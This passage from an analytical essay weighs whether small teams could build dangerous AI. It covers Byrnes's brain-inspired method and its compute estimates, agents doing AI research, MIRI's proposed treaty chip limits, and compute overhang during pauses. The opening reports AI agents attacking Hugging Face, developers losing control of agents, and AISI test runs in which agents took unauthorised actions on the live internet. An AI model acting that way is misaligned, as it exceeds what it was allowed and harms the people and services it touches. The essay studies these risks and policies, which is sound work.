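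The word "incident" has no agreed meaning. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or, if each agent is counted, as 700. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, while California's figure of more than 80 covers only cases in which OpenAI had lost control. These figures can't be counts of the same thing, and neither includes the total number of runs.

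In a test by AISI, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Cross. But AISI set up those runs itself, so the result reflects the models and AISI's test conditions rather than how careful different developers are.

A fair comparison would give large and small developers the same model and tasks, let each use its normal precautions, and have an outside observer record every unauthorised action and how long it took someone to stop it. If unauthorised actions normally occurred in 8% of runs, about 250 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate in one of them. That calculation requires the agents to be isolated from each other, because if they share even one message board, they can influence each other and hundreds of runs can amount to a single observation.

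## Whether a small team could still build the most dangerous systems

With present methods, a small team can't build anything as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It can only run or modify a model that a richer developer has released. That could change if somebody found a method that needs far less computation, or if AI agents could supply the ideas that a small team lacks. In either case, the early prediction would have been premature.

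### A method modelled on the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the fullest case for a cheaper method. He expects a small group to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything) with few resources and almost no warning.

Byrnes doubts that language models, which get most of their ability from imitating text that people wrote, will ever found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, so he reasons that some algorithm can. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that lies mostly in the cortex and that nobody has worked out yet.

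Byrnes also thinks the last stretch of development would be short. Language models become useful early because they copy what people already know, but a system that has to work things out for itself can do little of interest until its method is nearly complete. After that, more speed, more artificial neurons and more copies would soon take it past human ability. He guesses that going from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take up to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

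Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could use the method once it was known. This is close to the strong reading of the early prediction, but the substitution claim wouldn't apply to the discoverers, who would have succeeded through understanding, with little computation. Their imitators would need little computation and little understanding of their own, because they could rely on the published method.

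The first step is the weakest. Byrnes says in the essay that he believes language models won't reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for it there. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that they would plateau, and he admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him. He still thought they couldn't spend months building new concepts on top of other new concepts, because what they learn while working stays in the text they are processing and doesn't enter their parameters. This version is easier to test. Agents can already work for days, and if they learn to develop a new field over a year, Byrnes will lose his main reason for expecting a different method.

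### One gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming computer of that time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate assumes that researchers have known the method for three years and have had time to make it efficient.

He reasons from the number of connections in the brain, called synapses, and how often signals pass through them:

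*10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second*

The card can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes considers the upper figure generous, because a program could use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. For this reason, he would divide the estimate by something like 100, though he says he is not justifying that number.

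The memory estimate has held up less well. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books, but the card has only 24. Byrnes kept his overall estimate, and he argues that most of what a person knows is idle at any moment, so slower memory might be enough for the idle part. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought training would take around 1,000 cards because of memory.

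Training a language model takes vastly more computation than running it for a year, whereas Byrnes reckons that a person's first twenty years take only about twenty times as much as one year of adult work. In the 2025 essay he guesses that training the new kind of AI would take a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost less than $7,000. A thousand H100s for two weeks would cost about $670,000. A small company could afford any of these training runs, but an individual could afford only the cheaper ones.

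Byrnes's biggest worry about the estimate is that researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more computing power. The first such AI would then need a large data centre after all, and a company that owns one would probably build it.

### Whether someone would already have found it

Byrnes argues that a much better method for building AI could remain undiscovered, even though AI is very profitable. He associates with Christiano the objection that, given those profits, one would expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that when a technology promises huge profits, a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier is rare. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a $1 million prize, even though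 the proof may turn out to be elegant. His best evidence is the cortex, which can do things that no known algorithm can. This shows that a method exists, but people might still need a century to find it, or might find that it has no simple core.

A stronger objection, from a critic in the discussion below the essay, is that people will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. If that version needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, it will first become useful on a very large cluster. The critic expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and the earlier system to automate much of AI research.

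The critic also doubts that an AI would pass quickly through the human range. Byrnes's model for a system that does is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. The critic estimates that reaching a strongly superhuman level at Go took 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching a skilled human level. Before AlphaZero, programs took many years to get from ordinary to championship play in both games.

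Byrnes replies that language models already do what the worse version of a new method would do. Byrnes expects the method to attract little money, and nobody to run it on a large cluster, until it can do something language models can't, and by then it will be almost finished. The critic answers that developers could combine the new method with imitation of human text to get useful results earlier. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. For example, someone who hears a puzzling remark learns by asking what it means, and a reflex to repeat the remark would not help.

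Another commenter argues that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's method may therefore consist of perhaps twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover, and AI might improve gradually as researchers find them. A third replies that researchers who copy a finished design may not find its parts in the order they evolved. If they copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, for example, it might not run until they added the last piece.

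The critic has the better argument about who would build powerful AI first. According to the substitution claim, computation can make up for an incomplete method, so the developers with the most computation can make up for the most. The change from LSTMs to transformers, the best-measured change of method so far, also helped large training runs more than small ones. But the method could still become cheap later. The two sides mainly disagree about whether richer developers would already have powerful AI by then, and so whether the world would have had any time to prepare.

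### Small networks and narrow tests

Small networks can already do some difficult things. Byrnes estimates that superhuman chess takes a network of fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee's brain has perhaps a billion synapses. Reasoning from chess in 2018, Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI no more intelligent than a crow could easily outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

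The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, is a more recent example. It has only 7 million parameters and revises its answer repeatedly instead of producing it in one pass. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and about 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. On both tests it outscored several models with thousands of times as many parameters, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

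These results show that a good method can greatly reduce the computation needed for a suitable task. But the Tiny Recursive Model can't hold a conversation or write a program. It learned from puzzles like those it was tested on, including the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and from many altered copies of them. The large models had learned to do thousands of other things, and newer ones have since far surpassed its scores. Chess programs also have the advantage of fixed rules, a clear result for every game and unlimited practice. Someone who wanted an AI to plan a company or a laboratory project would have none of these, and no one has yet shown that a small network can do without them.

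### Agents that do the research

The second route doesn't require anyone on the team to understand much about intelligence. If AI agents can find better methods, the team can pay to use them by the hour instead of relying on its own understanding.

The alignment experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose agents cost about $4 an hour, are encouraging for such a team. Karpathy ran a similar experiment on capability in March 2026, when he left an agent for about two days to improve the program he had used to retrain GPT-2. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

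Karpathy's agent saved him a lot of tedious work, but an 11% gain is far from a new kind of AI. Making training a thousand times cheaper would take about sixty successive gains of that size, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. The agent also had an ideal task, because every change got a clear score within minutes.

Agents have done worse when they had to judge for themselves what was worth finding out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may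 do better, but the result suggests that engineering skill, which small teams have often lacked, is now easier to buy than good scientific judgement.

Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and doubts they will discover the next method by themselves. One of his readers thinks they would first have to become better researchers than people to do so. If so, the leading developers would have such agents before anyone else and could run many more of them. A small team would probably be working with agents some months older, on questions the leaders' agents had already had a chance to answer.

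The team would also need computation for its experiments, and how much depends on whether a small test can reveal a good idea's value. A thousand half-hour runs on one chip cost only about $1,000, and the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was already clear in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, so a team with cheap agents could have noticed it. Other ideas are much harder to test. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text, and a method for teaching an advanced model to reason may not work on a tiny one.

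Leading developers' use of computing suggests that experiments are still expensive. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, though not all of the rest went into looking for ideas. If computing for experiments is the main limit, AI agents will propose ideas faster than a poorly funded team can test them. This limit hardly exists in Byrnes's scenario, where even a complete training run costs only a few thousand dollars.

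### The prediction restated in 2022

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky returned to his early argument. The fourth item is that people can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power.

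This version fits later events better than the strong reading. In it, the leader builds the first dangerous system, and better algorithms matter as well as better chips. The careless actor in Yudkowsky's examples is usually Facebook AI Research, which belonged to one of the world's richest companies. An "eager open-source collaborative" appears only once, as the danger that would remain a year later if someone stopped Facebook.

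He also writes that an agreement among the powerful actors to hold back would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

### Limits that start at sixteen chips

In November 2025, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty aimed at bringing about such a halt. The United States and China would join first, and an international body would enforce limits on chips, training and research. The rental costs below again assume H100s at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation.

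| What the agreement would restrict | Limit | Approximate cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips outside a monitored site | 16 H100s or the equivalent | $500,000 to buy |
| Training without monitoring | 10²² FLOP | $16,000 to rent |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | $160,000 to rent |
| Any training, unless specially authorised | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million to rent |

These limits are far below the frontier. The final run of Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the agreement would allow, and DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times as much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the sixteen-chip limit as twice what the book had called clearly safe.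 That smaller number, eight H100s, would fit in the single machine on which Karpathy retrained GPT-2.

Limits this low make sense only if a small installation might be dangerous, though they don't show that MIRI considers this likely. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, better algorithms will let a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable system. The limit on clusters is also meant to stop a large developer from spreading its chips over many small sites and linking them.

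The limits work much better against known methods than against Byrnes's. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand years to repeat Grok 4's final run. Byrnes's ten H100s would perform only about 4 × 10²¹ operations in two weeks at 35% utilisation. That run would stay below both the chip limit and the monitoring threshold. MIRI itself says that clusters of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

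One reader of MIRI's explanation thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. That much computing would cost about $160 at the prices above. The reader considers a limit that low very impractical to enforce, and concludes that a good plan shouldn't depend on enforcing it.

The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient chips, decentralised training, and methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed for advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal to cap computation, would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. A lower cap can compensate for gradual progress, but a sudden discovery might reduce the necessary computation to a level no agency could detect. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2026) admit in the published version of MIRI's agreement that new development methods could make it less effective.

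### What happens during a pause

People who oppose a pause often argue that it would help less careful actors. Chips would keep getting cheaper and methods better while the leading companies waited. Whoever resumed could then make a sudden leap using the accumulated hardware, called a compute overhang. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued in 2023 that developing AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower transition because the overhang would be smaller.

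How much a pause by the leading companies helps others depends on whether chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose building a dangerous system would cost $1 billion when the pause begins. If better chips and algorithms together cut that cost by a factor of 4.2 each year, it falls to about $765,000 after five years. If algorithms stop improving and chips alone get 1.4× cheaper each year, it falls to about $186 million. If both stop improving, it remains $1 billion.

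The first case is probably too pessimistic about a pause by the leaders. Small developers learn from the leaders' publications and train on answers from the leaders' models, so they would slow down too if the leaders stopped. But the leaders don't do all the research, and a company that stopped training large models might move its researchers to work on better algorithms. A pause that covers only large training runs could then make the dangerous system cheaper to build while nobody builds it. Yudkowsky warned about this situation when he rejected relinquishment in 2001.

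MIRI accepts this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion from Altman's. It wants the halt to include hardware and research, so that less of an overhang builds up. One objection is that less safety-conscious countries would overtake those that stopped. MIRI argues that a treaty could work without every country, as long as its members controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Its proposal allows sanctions against countries that try to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The plan depends on AI continuing to need large numbers of advanced chips.

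Byrnes thinks the overhang argument comes too late, because if one gaming card is enough, the world already has far more chips than anyone would need, and a few more years of production would change little. He would still prefer AGI to arrive later, to give alignment research more time. But he is pessimistic about current efforts to delay it, which concentrate on language models. The researchers who worry him most work on small experimental models and publish their results, and they can present their work as a safer alternative to the large companies' products. He thinks trying to regulate such research is hopeless.

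Some also hope that careful developers who stay ahead could use their AI to protect everyone from careless ones. A pause would make this harder. Byrnes doubts that careful developers would do it, because institutions have so far failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though those institutions are far more powerful than the laboratories involved. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that protection would take a drastic intervention with an AI so powerful that it would itself be dangerous.

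The dispute matters much less for the short delays that companies have announced. During a six-week delay, a combined improvement of 4.2× a year lowers the cost of a fixed capability by about 15%. A careless actor who can't afford to build a dangerous system before such a delay will very rarely be able to afford it afterwards.
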